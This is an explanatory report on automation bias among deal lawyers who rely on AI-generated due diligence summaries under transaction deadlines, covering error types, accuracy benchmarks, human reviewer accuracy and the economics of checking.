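# Automation bias and over-reliance on AI summaries under transaction deadlines

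## What is automation bias, and how do deal deadlines shorten review?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Psychologists studied it in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it in hospitals and offices. It now matters to the lawyers, bankers and accountants who advise on company acquisitions. Before a buyer commits, these advisers carry out due diligence, an investigation of the company that consists largely of reading its documents. Many of them now read AI-generated summaries of those documents, and they work to a deadline. It is hard to establish whether the deadline makes them more likely to accept a wrong summary, because few researchers have run experiments on deal teams and most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

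### Commission, omission and complacency

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". This definition fits a person who dismisses contrary evidence better than one who never looks for it. *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA on her work with Kathleen Mosier, covers both cases by distinguishing two errors. A person makes a commission error by following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. A person makes an omission error by failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

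In a deal, a lawyer might read in a lease summary that the tenant may transfer the lease without the landlord's consent, and therefore leave the landlord off the list of people whose consent the buyer needs. If the lease in fact requires consent, the lawyer has made a commission error. An omission error can occur when the system lists every contract it finds with a change-of-control clause, a term that gives the other party rights (often a right to terminate) when the company gets a new owner. If the system misses a side letter that contains such a clause, the lawyer may never open the letter because it wasn't flagged.

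In each example, the machine's mistake and the reader's mistake are separate events. A summary may contain a fabrication, a statement with no basis in the documents, and do no harm because somebody catches it. Mondaq's *The Hidden Risks Of AI-Generated Due Diligence*, a practitioner's commentary, uses a hypothetical case to show why catching fabrications does little to catch omissions. A tool flags 47 change-of-control provisions, three of which do not exist, and misses two real ones in side letters. A lawyer who compared all 47 entries with their contracts would find the three fabrications but not the two missed provisions, because nothing in the list refers to the side letters.

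Complacency, a related idea that people often confuse with automation bias, means too little monitoring. A partner who checks one entry in two hundred because the tool has been right all month is complacent even on a day when every entry is correct. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A lawyer who negotiates the purchase agreement while a tool reads the contracts is in roughly that position.

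Researchers differ on how to separate automation bias from complacency. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, so Skitka's omission errors would count as complacency. Skitka's grouping, which treats both kinds of error as automation bias, is more useful for documents. A one-page summary can contain a wrong statement and leave out a material fact, and a reader who accepts it has in both cases relied on the summary instead of searching. Skitka also had an empirical reason for her grouping. Her participants missed more of the same events when they had an aid than when they had none, which general inattention would not explain.

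Reliance is not a fault in itself. In that experiment, which used a simulated flight task, people with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for people without it, although they did worse on the events that the aid failed to announce. Reliance is justified when the reader has good grounds to think the output is accurate enough for its purpose and the burden of checking would outweigh the harm from the errors it would likely prevent. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output when a reasonable check would have revealed the error. An accepted error therefore does not by itself prove over-reliance, and a deal can turn out well even if nobody took care.

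The terms for over- and under-reliance on automation go back to Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who in 1997 called the first "misuse" and the second "disuse". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) applies the distinction to language models, the systems that write the summaries. The paper adds that trust guides a person's intention to rely on a system, but the wish to save time or reduce workload also affects what the person does. A lawyer facing a deadline may therefore use a summary despite distrusting it.

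It is unclear how far the cockpit findings apply to deal review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools, including tools for medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. Checking also takes longer in a deal. Skitka's participants had accurate gauges on the same screen as the faulty aid and could compare the two at a glance. A lawyer has to open a contract, find the clause and often trace a defined term through several pages. If people skip a check that takes a second, there is little reason to expect them to be more diligent about one that takes twenty minutes, but this is an inference that experiments on gauges cannot confirm.

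### How an acquisition runs, and who sets the dates

The seller usually decides when possible buyers can start reviewing its documents. Its advisers load contracts, accounts, employment records and other files into an online store called a data room, then open it on the chosen day. In an auction, the seller also sets the dates for bids. A buyer whose offer appeals to the seller then signs a letter of intent, which records the price and main terms but generally does not oblige either side to complete the deal.

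That letter often grants an exclusivity period, an agreed number of weeks in which the seller may not negotiate with anyone else. The two sides bargain over its length because the buyer wants time to read and the seller worries that rival bidders will lose interest. Euronext's *Due diligence when buying a business* gives an indicative timetable in which data room set-up and document review take up the first two weeks after the letter in a small, straightforward deal and weeks two to six in a large one.

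Next, the parties sign the purchase agreement, which binds the buyer, subject to any conditions it contains. They negotiate the signing date, but the end of exclusivity, a lender's expiring offer or a rival bid may leave them little choice. At closing, the buyer pays and takes ownership. This can happen on the same day as signing or many months later. If competition authorities or other regulators must approve the deal, they largely determine the closing date.

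Signing is the most important date for the reviewer because, until then, a buyer who discovers a problem can ask for a lower price or contractual protection, or walk away. Afterward, the buyer generally has a signed agreement and perhaps a claim for compensation. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026), a commentary on private equity deals, lists fraud and breach of representations (the seller's contractual statements about the company) among the claims that could follow when a buyer fails to investigate AI output thoroughly.

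### One clause on its way to the board

In a hypothetical deal, a buyer is acquiring a group whose subsidiary makes hospital beds. The subsidiary's largest customer can terminate its contract on thirty days' notice after a change of control. The contract defines that term eleven pages earlier, and the definition includes a change in the ownership of any parent company. A reviewer has to connect the two clauses to see that buying the parent gives the customer the right to terminate.

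The AI summary of the contract reads, "Customer may terminate if the supplier is sold." This is accurate but omits that the customer may also terminate if the supplier's parent company is sold. A junior lawyer compiling a table of 300 contracts enters "change of control: direct sale of supplier only". The partner in charge relies on the table and writes in a memo that this transaction would not trigger any major customer's right to terminate. The board paper's only line on the matter is "Legal review identified no material customer risk."

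Twelve people on the buyer's side now depend on that clause. The associate saw the summary and a link to the contract. The partner saw the table, the company's general counsel and its banker saw the memo, and eight directors saw the board paper. At most one of the twelve has read the clause, and only if the associate followed the link.

Checks between the layers would not help much. A partner who compares the memo with the table will find that they agree, because both repeat the same mistake from an earlier layer. Their agreement is evidence of careful copying, not of what the contract says. The wording also gets firmer at each layer, and a director cannot tell whether a line in the board paper rests on a lawyer's reading or on a summary that nobody checked.

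Law firms had this chain of summaries long before they had language models, since partners have always read associates' tables and directors have rarely read contracts. Now the first summary may come from a model instead of a person who has read the document. One practitioner complains on Mondaq that partners skim polished AI memos and that in-house teams forward AI summaries to their boards without stress-testing them. This is an impression that no count supports, but the structure of the work makes it plausible.

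### Calendar time and reading time

Due diligence has mostly been taking more calendar time. Researchers at Bayes Business School in London analysed more than 900 merger and acquisition (M&A) deals announced between 2013 and 2023, using records from SS&C Intralinks, a data room company that commissioned the work. They found that an average of 203 days passed between the opening of the data room and the public announcement of the deal, up from 124 in their earlier study (Mahony, *Cautious M&A investors investing in extensive due diligence*). Practitioners whom Mergermarket interviewed for the study attributed the increase to new regulation, environmental and social questions, political uncertainty and sellers who were slow to supply documents.

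Many deals took far less time than the average of 203 days. In SS&C Intralinks' *The Dynamics of Due Diligence*, the fuller account of the same study, the shortest third of deals averaged 49 days and the longest third 429. Deals of medium length, about 139 days, were the most likely to complete, and their buyers' shares beat the benchmark by an average of 4 per cent over a period ending a year after completion. The effect of short diligence on returns is unclear because SS&C Intralinks reports a gain of 2 per cent, while Mahony, describing the same study, reports a loss of 2 per cent. Either figure would be only a correlation, since buyers may hurry over a company because it is simple or because somebody else wants it, and either reason could affect the result.

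More recent figures come from data room companies' own platforms. Ideals' *M&A Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the average deal took 264 days in 2025, up from 205 in 2020. Ideals' *M&A Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026) puts deals that closed in the first half of 2026 at 253 days, about 4 per cent fewer than a year before. Datasite's *M&A Momentum Builds as Global Deal Kickoffs Rise 31% in 1H26* (2026) gives a median of 181 days for diligence, unchanged from a year earlier, although sellers' preparation time fell from 14 days to 12. These companies sell AI features for data rooms and have an interest in showing that deals are speeding up, which makes the flat diligence figure rather more credible. That figure also contradicts a forecast from around 2020, when Datasite's *AI to Speed Up M&A* predicted, based on a survey of over 2,200 practitioners, that technology such as AI would cut diligence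 from three to six months to less than one month by 2025.

Some of the added time in deals comes after signing, when the buyer has already committed itself, so it cannot help a reviewer. McKinsey's *Decoding deal delays* reports a median of about 6.4 months between signing and closing, a quarter longer than twenty years ago, with regulatory scrutiny as a primary cause.

A long deadline can still leave little time to read each document. The time available per document is the number of reviewers, times the days they have, times the hours they read each day, divided by the number of documents. Mondaq treats a data room of 1,500 documents as ordinary for a mid-sized acquisition. Five lawyers who read that many documents for eight hours a day over ten days have 400 hours between them, or 16 minutes a document. Two lawyers who read for eight hours a day over twenty days have 320 hours, or just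 under 13 minutes a document, so their review is more hurried even though it lasts twice as long. Time pressure in the strict sense, meaning less time than a person needs to work at their usual standard, depends on the minutes available per document and on how difficult the documents are.

Deal timelines also include a lot of waiting. If a seller uploads a contract three days before signing, its reviewer has three days, however long ago the data room opened. Jerome Pottier (2026), in *The 'wait-then-sprint' pattern in modern dealmaking*, describes buyers who hesitate for a long time and then compress diligence, approvals and closing once a process goes live. Pottier is an executive at Datasite and this is his reading of the market, but it would explain why deals take a long time on average while deal lawyers describe being rushed. Data from Ideals point in a similar direction. Time spent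 in the data room rose from 219 to 237 hours per deal, about 8 per cent, while deals got shorter. Ideals does not divide those hours by the number of documents, or separate lawyers who read from staff who upload, so the figure cannot show whether each contract got more attention or less.

### AI in diligence in late 2026

Large law firms have moved from trying out general chatbots to building their own systems. The most relevant case is Ropes & Gray, a US firm with a large deals practice. Ropes & Gray (2025) announced that its deal teams would use Hebbia, an AI research platform, to extract data faster. The firm is now building a diligence tool with OpenAI. Sugue (2026) reports in *Ropes & Gray develops OpenAI tool for deal diligence* that the system is meant to follow the steps lawyers take through a data room and produce issue-level reports in hours, where teams of lawyers now need several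 days. An issue-level report sets out the problems found across the documents, such as missing consents or litigation risks, so its reader is one step further from the contracts than someone reading a summary of a single contract. Ropes & Gray says that lawyers will oversee the output. It has not disclosed when it will deploy the tool, and Sugue gives no accuracy figure.

Other firms are also building or adopting AI tools. The Ropes & Gray project became public alongside Astra for Law, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model with settings and tools for legal work, which OpenAI launched on 17 September (*Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026). Sullivan & Cromwell has built a tool on its own negotiating playbooks that flags risks in agreements and suggests amendments, according to Legal Cheek's *Top US law firms back OpenAI's new legal platform* (2026), and Latham & Watkins is helping OpenAI design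 controls on who may see which client's information. Willkie (2026) announced a firmwide rollout of ChatGPT Enterprise in July. Legal Cheek's *Willkie teams up with OpenAI to build legal tech tools* (2026) adds that Shoosmiths has developed a contract review tool with Microsoft and that Kirkland & Ellis has set aside $500 million for its own platform. These announcements are better evidence of what firms intend than of what their associates do in practice.

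Survey evidence is more limited. Ideals cites a Bain finding that 45 per cent of M&A practitioners use AI, and a McKinsey finding that 40 per cent have seen particular phases of a deal run 30 to 50 per cent faster. Ideals' own survey covered only a little over 100 dealmakers, and Ideals sells to dealmakers, so its results are only suggestive. In that survey, 59 per cent named efficiency and speed as a main benefit of AI tools, and about one in five named better accuracy or fewer errors.

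When a tool produces in hours a report that used to take days, someone has to decide how to use the time saved. Ropes & Gray expects its lawyers to spend more time on legal analysis, deal structuring and advice to clients. Ideals suggests that early gains in speed have often gone into deeper analysis, which would help to explain why timelines did not shrink. A team could also use the time to check the report against the contracts. But a bidder in an auction always has a reason to offer the seller an earlier signing date instead, and the saved hours are then no longer available for checking the report.

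## What mistakes do machine-generated summaries make, and which can a reader see?

Many legal AI tools link each statement in a summary to the passage it came from. The link helps readers catch statements that misreport the passage. But when the right answer depends on another document, the link leads to a real clause that agrees with the summary, and the reader has no reason to look further. Tests from late 2026 suggest that the best systems now seldom invent contract terms. They still omit or misjudge some of what an expert reviewer would require, and many of those errors are hard to detect from the summary alone.

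### A licence and its side letter

Suppose a buyer wants to acquire a company that makes surgical cameras under a patent licence. Clause 14.2 of the licence, signed in 2022, lets the licensor terminate on ninety days' notice if control of the company changes without the licensor's written consent, which may not be unreasonably withheld. Clause 1.1 defines a change of control as the purchase of more than half the shares in the company or its parent.

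In 2024 the parties signed a side letter, a separate agreement that changes the main contract. The letter cuts the notice period to ten days and lets the licensor refuse consent for any reason. The seller's staff uploaded the licence to a folder of intellectual property agreements and the letter to a folder of general correspondence.

The table gives a correct summary of these terms and three faulty ones.

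| Version | Summary | Linked sources | What the reader finds there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "If anyone buys more than half of the company or its parent without the licensor's written consent, the licensor may terminate on ten days' notice. The licensor may refuse consent for any reason." | Clauses 1.1 and 14.2; side letter | Passages that together support both sentences |
| Misquotation | "If anyone buys more than half of the company or its parent without the licensor's written consent, the licensor may terminate on thirty days' notice. The licensor may refuse consent for any reason." | Clauses 1.1 and 14.2; side letter | A side letter that reads "ten days" |
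| Dropped qualification | "If anyone buys more than half of the company or its parent, the licensor may terminate on ten days' notice." | Clauses 1.1 and 14.2; side letter | A clause that applies only if the licensor has not consented |
| Missed side letter | "If anyone buys more than half of the company or its parent without the licensor's written consent, the licensor may terminate on ninety days' notice. The licensor may not unreasonably withhold consent." | Clauses 1.1 and 14.2 | Clauses that agree with the summary in every detail |

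A reader who opens the links will catch the misquotation in a minute or two. They can also catch the dropped qualification if they read past the words about termination to the end of the sentence in clause 14.2. Omitting the qualification would make the buyer too pessimistic, since the licensor's consent would remove the problem.

Missing the side letter does more damage. The buyer may sign first and ask for consent afterwards, believing that the licensor has to be reasonable and that the company would keep the patents for three months in any case. But the licensor could demand a high price for its consent, or refuse and end the licence on ten days' notice. Neither link leads to the letter, so the reader can find the mistake only by searching the data room for other documents between the same two parties.

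### How the errors arise

A language model writes a summary from the passages it receives and from patterns it learned in training. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of research on false output, distinguishes extractive summaries, which select sentences from the source, from abstractive ones, which paraphrase it. Abstractive summaries are more prone to false statements, but deal teams mostly need them because a table of 300 contracts has no room for whole clauses.

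A model can fabricate a clause by adding one that contracts of that kind usually contain. According to Mondaq, it can also treat language from neighbouring contracts as relevant context and report a provision that the contract under review lacks. If the summary gives a clause number, the reader can look it up and find that the clause is missing or concerns something else. Without a number, the reader has to search the whole contract to establish that the provision isn't there.

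In a misquotation, the clause exists but the summary changes its words or figures. Software can catch some of these errors before a person reads anything. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a due diligence system that the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS is developing with the law firm GÖRG. LEXI returns the supporting words from the contract with each answer, and highlights them on the page only if it finds them in the document's text. A highlight shows that the quoted words exist, but the answer beside them may still misreport them. If the document is a scan, LEXI searches the text that character-recognition software produced. If that software turned a 10 into a 70, the wrong quotation would match the wrong text, and a reader could find the mistake only by checking the image of the page.

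A missed item is a material fact that appears in the documents but not in the summary. Sometimes the tool stops too early. In the *Vals Legal AI Report*, a February 2025 test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, four legal AI tools had to extract every passage about disclaimers of warranties from material that contained three such clauses. Each tool found at least one, but none found all three. Tools also miss items because of unfamiliar wording. In one test question, the contract promised to treat a customer no worse than any other but didn't use the legal name for such a promise, a most-favoured-nation clause. Three of the four tools failed to extract it.

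A tool can also miss an item by putting the document in the wrong category. LEXI sorts each document into one of 72 types, and the type determines what it looks for in the text. If it classed the side letter as routine correspondence, it might never search the letter for change-of-control terms. Hübers and colleagues tested the sorting on two small data rooms from real German deals. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode on, ranked the correct type first for 98.1 per cent of 76 documents in one room and 95.2 per cent of 73 in the other. In the second room, three or four documents would therefore stay misclassified until a lawyer corrected them.

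*ContractEval* (2025), a test of clause-level contract review, reports how often models answer "no related clause" when there is one. Because such an answer has no passage to link to, a reader can disprove it only by searching the contract and, if the clause is in a separate document, the rest of the data room.

*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that breaking a contract into short pieces before a model reads it separates clauses from their definitions. The paper's baseline used pieces of 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, which is shorter than many termination clauses. LEXI uses overlapping pieces of several pages each, then calls a model again to reconcile the answers. This should help when a definition is elsewhere in the same contract, but not when an amendment is in another file. LEXI is planned to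 match amendments to the agreements they change, but does not do so yet.

A reader can find a definition that is far from the clause that uses it, like the one in the hospital-bed contract, by looking up each defined term. Finding an amendment takes more work, because the reader has to search the data room for later documents between the parties and may have to ask the seller whether there are others.

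A register of amendments would shorten that search, but an incomplete register can mislead an AI checker. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested models that check other models' answers. They used 48 cases in which an answer cited an internet technical standard that had been replaced by another. They then deleted half of the replacements from a register of the standards, so that it listed those 24 old standards as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 affected errors when given only the texts of both standards, but just one when also given the faulty register. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine. Warning the models that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for all three, but also led to some false alarms.

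These were technical standards that another document had replaced outright, whereas the side letter changes part of one clause. The checkers also had both texts. In the licence example, nobody has supplied the side letter with the licence, so even a checker that ignored the register would have nothing to compare. A model that does receive an amendment still has to apply it correctly. Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Prior and colleagues in which models rewrote statutes to include later amendments. The results were exact in half of the cases with a single amendment and in 21 per cent of those with a chain of amendments.

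People drop qualifications too. One question in the Vals AI test asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach. The lawyers correctly answered that it could but left out the cure period, the time a party sometimes has to fix a breach. All the AI tools included it. On another question, about new reporting rules for investment advisers, most of the tools omitted the $5,000 threshold above which the duty applies. A reader can usually recover a missing condition by reading the whole cited passage and any other clause it is subject to.

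A tool that works by retrieval can merge facts from two documents. It searches a collection for passages that resemble the question and gives the best matches to a model, which writes its answer from them. Contracts of one type share so much wording that the search often returns passages from the wrong one. Reuter and colleagues ran a standard retrieval system on questions about non-disclosure agreements in a pool of 362 documents, and over 95 per cent of the passages it returned came from the wrong document. This is not the rate of wrong answers, because a model may still answer correctly if the right passage is among those returned. The researchers greatly reduced the problem by attaching a summary of the whole document, about 150 characters long, to each passage.

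A tool that reads one contract at a time avoids most of the risk of mixing up documents. But when a team puts a question to the whole data room, the answer might combine the rent from one lease with the expiry date from another, and its link might lead to a genuine clause in the wrong lease. The reader therefore has to check the parties and the date on the lease's first page as well as the clause.

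Automated checks for false statements may not detect omissions. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a checker for summaries of financial texts that distinguishes ten kinds of error, including wrong numbers, invented details, merged claims and dropped qualifiers. All ten concern claims the summary makes, so a summary that never mentions a side letter to a licence would pass, especially if the checker received only the licence as its source.

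### Accuracy tests from 2025 and 2026

The February 2025 results from Vals AI are now mostly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced those it tested. Large law firms supplied 20 documents and listed the 197 facts that good summaries of them had to contain. A language model then marked each fact as present or absent. Summaries by CoCounsel, from Thomson Reuters, included 77.2 per cent of the facts, Harvey Assistant's 72.1, Oliver's 62.4 and Vincent AI's 58.9. In a separate extraction test, with 30 questions about 29 documents, the four tools scored between 64.0 and 75.1 per cent.

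The summarisation score counts the required facts that appear in a summary, so it mainly measures omissions. A tool could add a false statement without necessarily losing marks. Vendors could withdraw a product before publication, as LexisNexis did in both of these tests, and withdrawals may have made the field look stronger than it was. A later Vals AI study, *VLAIR*, covers only legal research.

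Newer tests use longer tasks. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. In each task, an AI agent (a model that can open files and work through many steps) receives source documents and must produce a finished piece of legal work. One public example requires a report on the change-of-control and assignment provisions in an acquisition's data room. Harvey uses an all-pass standard, which counts a task as complete only if the output meets every criterion (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*).

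Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* tests AI systems on 120 private tasks from Harvey in 24 areas of law. It averages the verdicts of three AI judges and gives no credit for work that contains a material fabrication. Astra for Law 6.2, a November version of OpenAI's legal system, had the highest score in late 2026. It met 94.4 per cent of the criteria but passed only 20.8 per cent of the tasks. The pass rate can be this much lower because each task has many criteria. If a task had thirty, and the system had a 94.4 per cent chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all thirty about 18 per cent of the time.

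The same test shows why a reader should ask about fabrications and omissions separately. Astra for Law 6.2 made 0.03 material fabrications per task, or about one in every 33 tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met slightly more of the criteria, 96.0 per cent, but made 1.68 material fabrications per task. A firm that chose its tool by the share of criteria met would pick Muse Spark, which made over fifty times as many seriously misleading statements. Astra failed far more often by not meeting criteria, which happened for 5.6 per cent of them. That figure is not purely a rate of missed facts, because some of the unmet criteria will reflect weak analysis or advice.

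Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* also uses Harvey's private tasks, with two AI judges and a score based on the criteria alone. On 19 November 2026 Gemini 4 Argon led, passing 27.08 per cent of tasks and meeting 96.3 per cent of criteria overall and 97.3 per cent in corporate M&A. Vals AI cautions that its scores are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis, and the rankings differ considerably. GPT-6.2 Astra comes second in one and twelfth in the other, so neither is a safe guide to which model a deal team should buy.

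Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested how much a full data room adds to the difficulty by asking six models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. The models answered between 83 and 89 per cent correctly with only the relevant files, and between 68 and 81 per cent with the whole room, including irrelevant documents. On questions that needed two linked look-ups, they still scored 92 per cent or better in the full room. The licence example needs about three, for the clause, the definition and the side letter. On questions of that length, the models scored between 85 and 96 per cent with the relevant files and between 70 and 89 per cent with the full room.

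Sánchez works for Toryx, the company behind the test, and reports that some of his conclusions depend on the grading method. He also found two of the 41 questions defective. A cap on searching may explain part of the decline for two of the models, which gave 20 and 55 per cent of their full-room answers after using up their search budget. The other four rarely or never reached the cap and still did worse, so the extra documents probably made the task harder.

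*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Julius, tested AI models on harder tasks. Its 21 private equity and investment banking tasks came with an average of 19 files each and would each take a professional about 27 hours. Graders marked both the results and the steps behind them against an average of 84 criteria per task. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 57.6 per cent of the criteria. Because there were so few tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 49.5 to 66.2, and the next three models were not statistically distinguishable from GPT-6 Astra.

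Several failures in that study would be hard to catch for a reader who relies on links. In a pharmaceutical royalty task, models correctly applied payment caps and milestone rules to a forecast that left out an entire sales channel. In an acquisition task, the buyer could have lowered its offer by $1.25 million by moving the closing date. In several attempts, leading models identified the buyer's right to choose the date but never concluded that moving it could lower the offer. A link to the clause would have confirmed the right, but the reader would have had to work out its value unaided.

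A perfect score on a small sample also doesn't show that a tool is free of errors. A human expert compared 41 of LEXI's answers about German documents with reference answers and found that all 41 matched, but Hübers and colleagues call the sample too small for a reliable estimate. If LEXI got 7 per cent of such answers wrong, it would still get 41 in a row right about one time in twenty. At that error rate, a table with one answer for each of 300 contracts would contain about 21 wrong entries.

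### How accurate are lawyers without AI?

In the February 2025 test, the lawyers' summaries contained 50.3 per cent of the required facts, a lower score than any of the tools achieved. Vals AI's partner, Cognia Law, recruited independent lawyers, who had two weeks for the work and did not know they were in a study. On extraction the lawyers scored 71.1 per cent, above two of the tools and below the other two. When a question asked for 40 pieces of information from three credit agreements, they got 39.2 per cent right, while the tools ranged from 11.7 to 61.7 per cent.

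These scores probably understate what the lawyers noticed. The lawyers wrote much shorter answers than the tools, and a fact they read but thought too obvious to mention scored the same as one they never saw. The firms that set the test also decided which facts a summary needed. But a partner who has only the summary still misses any fact the lawyer left out for brevity.

Older evidence comes from litigation and regulatory investigations, where reviewers decide whether each document is relevant to a request. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) started from a review by contract lawyers for Verizon in response to a Second Request, a US government demand for documents when it examines a merger. Two new teams of professional reviewers and two computer systems reclassified a sample of the documents. According to OrcaTec (2010), the computers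 were at least as consistent as the human reviewers in separating relevant from irrelevant documents. OrcaTec was Roitblat's company and worked in this field, so it had a commercial interest in that result.

Disagreement of this kind is common. Barnett and Godjevac (2011), who worked for a company that provided document review services, compared seven groups of reviewers and found low agreement among them, with no pair of groups clearly better than the rest. As a rough expectation, if one reviewer marks 100 documents as relevant, a second will mark about 67 of them, and a third will agree with both on only about 45. The first reviewer may have marked some of the other 33 wrongly, so the second did not necessarily miss all of them.

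Reviewers disagree partly about where to draw the line between relevant and irrelevant documents. OrcaTec (2011) explains that a reviewer's decision depends on how strong the evidence in a document is, how sensitive the reviewer is to it, how common relevant documents are in the collection and the consequences of each kind of mistake. Two careful lawyers can therefore read the same email and classify it differently. They should agree more often on whether a licence contains a change-of-control clause, because that question leaves less room for judgement. The litigation figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often a deal lawyer would overlook such a clause, but they do show that a single human review is not an error-free standard for measuring a machine.

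Spellbook, which sells AI software for contracts, claims that 60 per cent of more than 3,000 agreements filed with the US securities regulator contained drafting issues (Carolino, 2026, *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*). Many were minor, and Spellbook rated 2.5 per cent as high-risk, mostly in provisions on payment, liability and disputes. The company has an obvious interest in that finding, which concerns how well lawyers write contracts and does not show how often they miss something when they read one. If the claim is roughly right, though, some summaries will accurately report a mistake already in the contract, and a reader who follows the link will find the same mistake there.

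## Why would a careful professional accept a summary without checking it?

Lawyers who know that AI summaries contain errors may still have good reason to leave a particular one unchecked. Most checks find nothing, and each takes time that could go to other work. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the statement is wrong, d the chance that the check finds the error, L the loss if the error stands, and c the cost of the check.

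Suppose 2 per cent of the entries in a table of contracts are wrong, a lawyer who opens the contract would notice 80 per cent of the errors, and an uncorrected error would cost the buyer $50,000. The expected gain from checking an entry is 0.02 × 0.8 × $50,000, or $800. If the check takes 12 minutes at $600 an hour, it costs $120, so the lawyer should check the entry.

Now suppose the parties sign tomorrow morning and the lawyer can't finish everything. The same 12 minutes could go to a different check with an expected gain of $1,000. Checking the first entry now means giving up that $1,000, so skipping it is the better choice, even though the entry is no more reliable than before. At a cost of $120, the lawyer should check any entry with more than a 0.3 per cent chance of error, but at $1,000 the threshold rises to 2.5 per cent, just above the tool's error rate.

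*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) derives a rule for when readers should ignore, trust or verify research papers. Trusting a wrong paper does damage, while verifying it leaves only the errors that the check misses but takes attention, which Kuhle values at what it would be worth in its best other use. As AI makes papers easier to write, more of them compete for the same attention, and its value rises until readers verify almost nothing and rely on the author's reputation. In this model, halving readers' total attention has exactly the same effect on what they verify as halving the effort of writing a paper. A deadline that halves the available hours should therefore affect checking much as a large increase in documents would, although Kuhle's result is purely theoretical and concerns research, not deals.

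The value of d depends on the kind of error. In the surgical-camera licence, opening the links has a high d for the misquoted notice period but a d of zero for the missing side letter, no matter how large the loss. Searching the data room has a higher d for the letter but would take far more than 12 minutes.

### Reasoned skipping, bias and private incentives

A lawyer who skips an entry to make a more valuable check has made a reasoned decision, even if the entry turns out to be wrong. The decision is biased when the lawyer misjudges p, d or L. If they believe that the tool errs once in 500 entries instead of once in 50, they will value the check at $80 and skip it even with a free afternoon. If they overestimate d, they will make a quick check and then treat the entry as settled.

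People can also skip too many checks without misjudging anything, because most of the loss falls on someone else. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI system and how thoroughly to verify the result. In the paper's illustrative settings, turning a failure into a success is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so the worker may verify less than the institution would want, even though the model includes no psychological bias. In the example above, an associate who also puts the cost of a check at $120 would check only if their own share of the loss exceeded $7,500.

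Huang and colleagues also find that a slight difference in the ability to spot AI errors can separate a worker who delegates and verifies from one who delegates without verifying, or who does the whole task by hand. If this holds outside the model, two associates of nearly equal skill could treat the same table very differently.

### How a clean record builds trust

Lawyers usually have to estimate a tool's error rate from experience, and experience with a good tool can easily mislead them. If each summary independently has a 2 per cent chance of containing an error, about 36 per cent of lawyers who checked 50 summaries each and caught every error would still never have seen one (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

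Few lawyers check every summary, and nobody catches every error. A lawyer who checks ten of the 50 summaries, and would notice four in five of the errors in them, has an 85 per cent chance of finding none. Lawyers who check less find fewer errors, so they see less reason to check the next summary. Omissions make the summaries seem even more reliable than they are, because a lawyer may learn of a missed side letter only when the licensor ends the licence, perhaps a year after closing.

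In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe reliability as the strongest influence on trust in automation. Failures, particularly the first, can sharply reduce that trust. They also note a paradox from earlier research: greater accuracy can make automation bias more likely, because people stop questioning a system they consider highly reliable.

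The effect could be large enough to cancel the benefit of a better tool. Suppose a tool gets 10 per cent of entries wrong, and a wary team checks them all and catches four out of every five errors, leaving 2 per cent of entries wrong. If the team switches to a tool that gets only 2.5 per cent wrong and stops checking, all of those errors remain, so the final table is slightly worse than before. Whether the many hours saved justify the extra errors depends again on L and c.

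Lawyers may also learn little about a tool's accuracy on one kind of document from its good record on another. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on reliance on legal AI, adopts the principle that trust should reflect what a system can do in each function, not the system as a whole. Fifty correct summaries of standard leases are weak evidence that a tool will correctly summarise a negotiated patent licence with later amendments. The 36 per cent calculation doesn't account for this difference because it uses the same chance of error for every summary.

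### Attention to other work

If manual tasks take up a reviewer's attention, the reviewer may never consciously make the choice that the inequality describes. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described this competition for attention in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

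During a deal, someone is usually waiting for the work a lawyer does by hand. The seller's lawyers call about a draft of the purchase agreement, and the client wants an answer about the price. But nobody is waiting for the lawyer to check a particular entry in a long table of contracts. Since an unchecked entry looks the same as a checked one, the lawyer can put off checking without anyone noticing.

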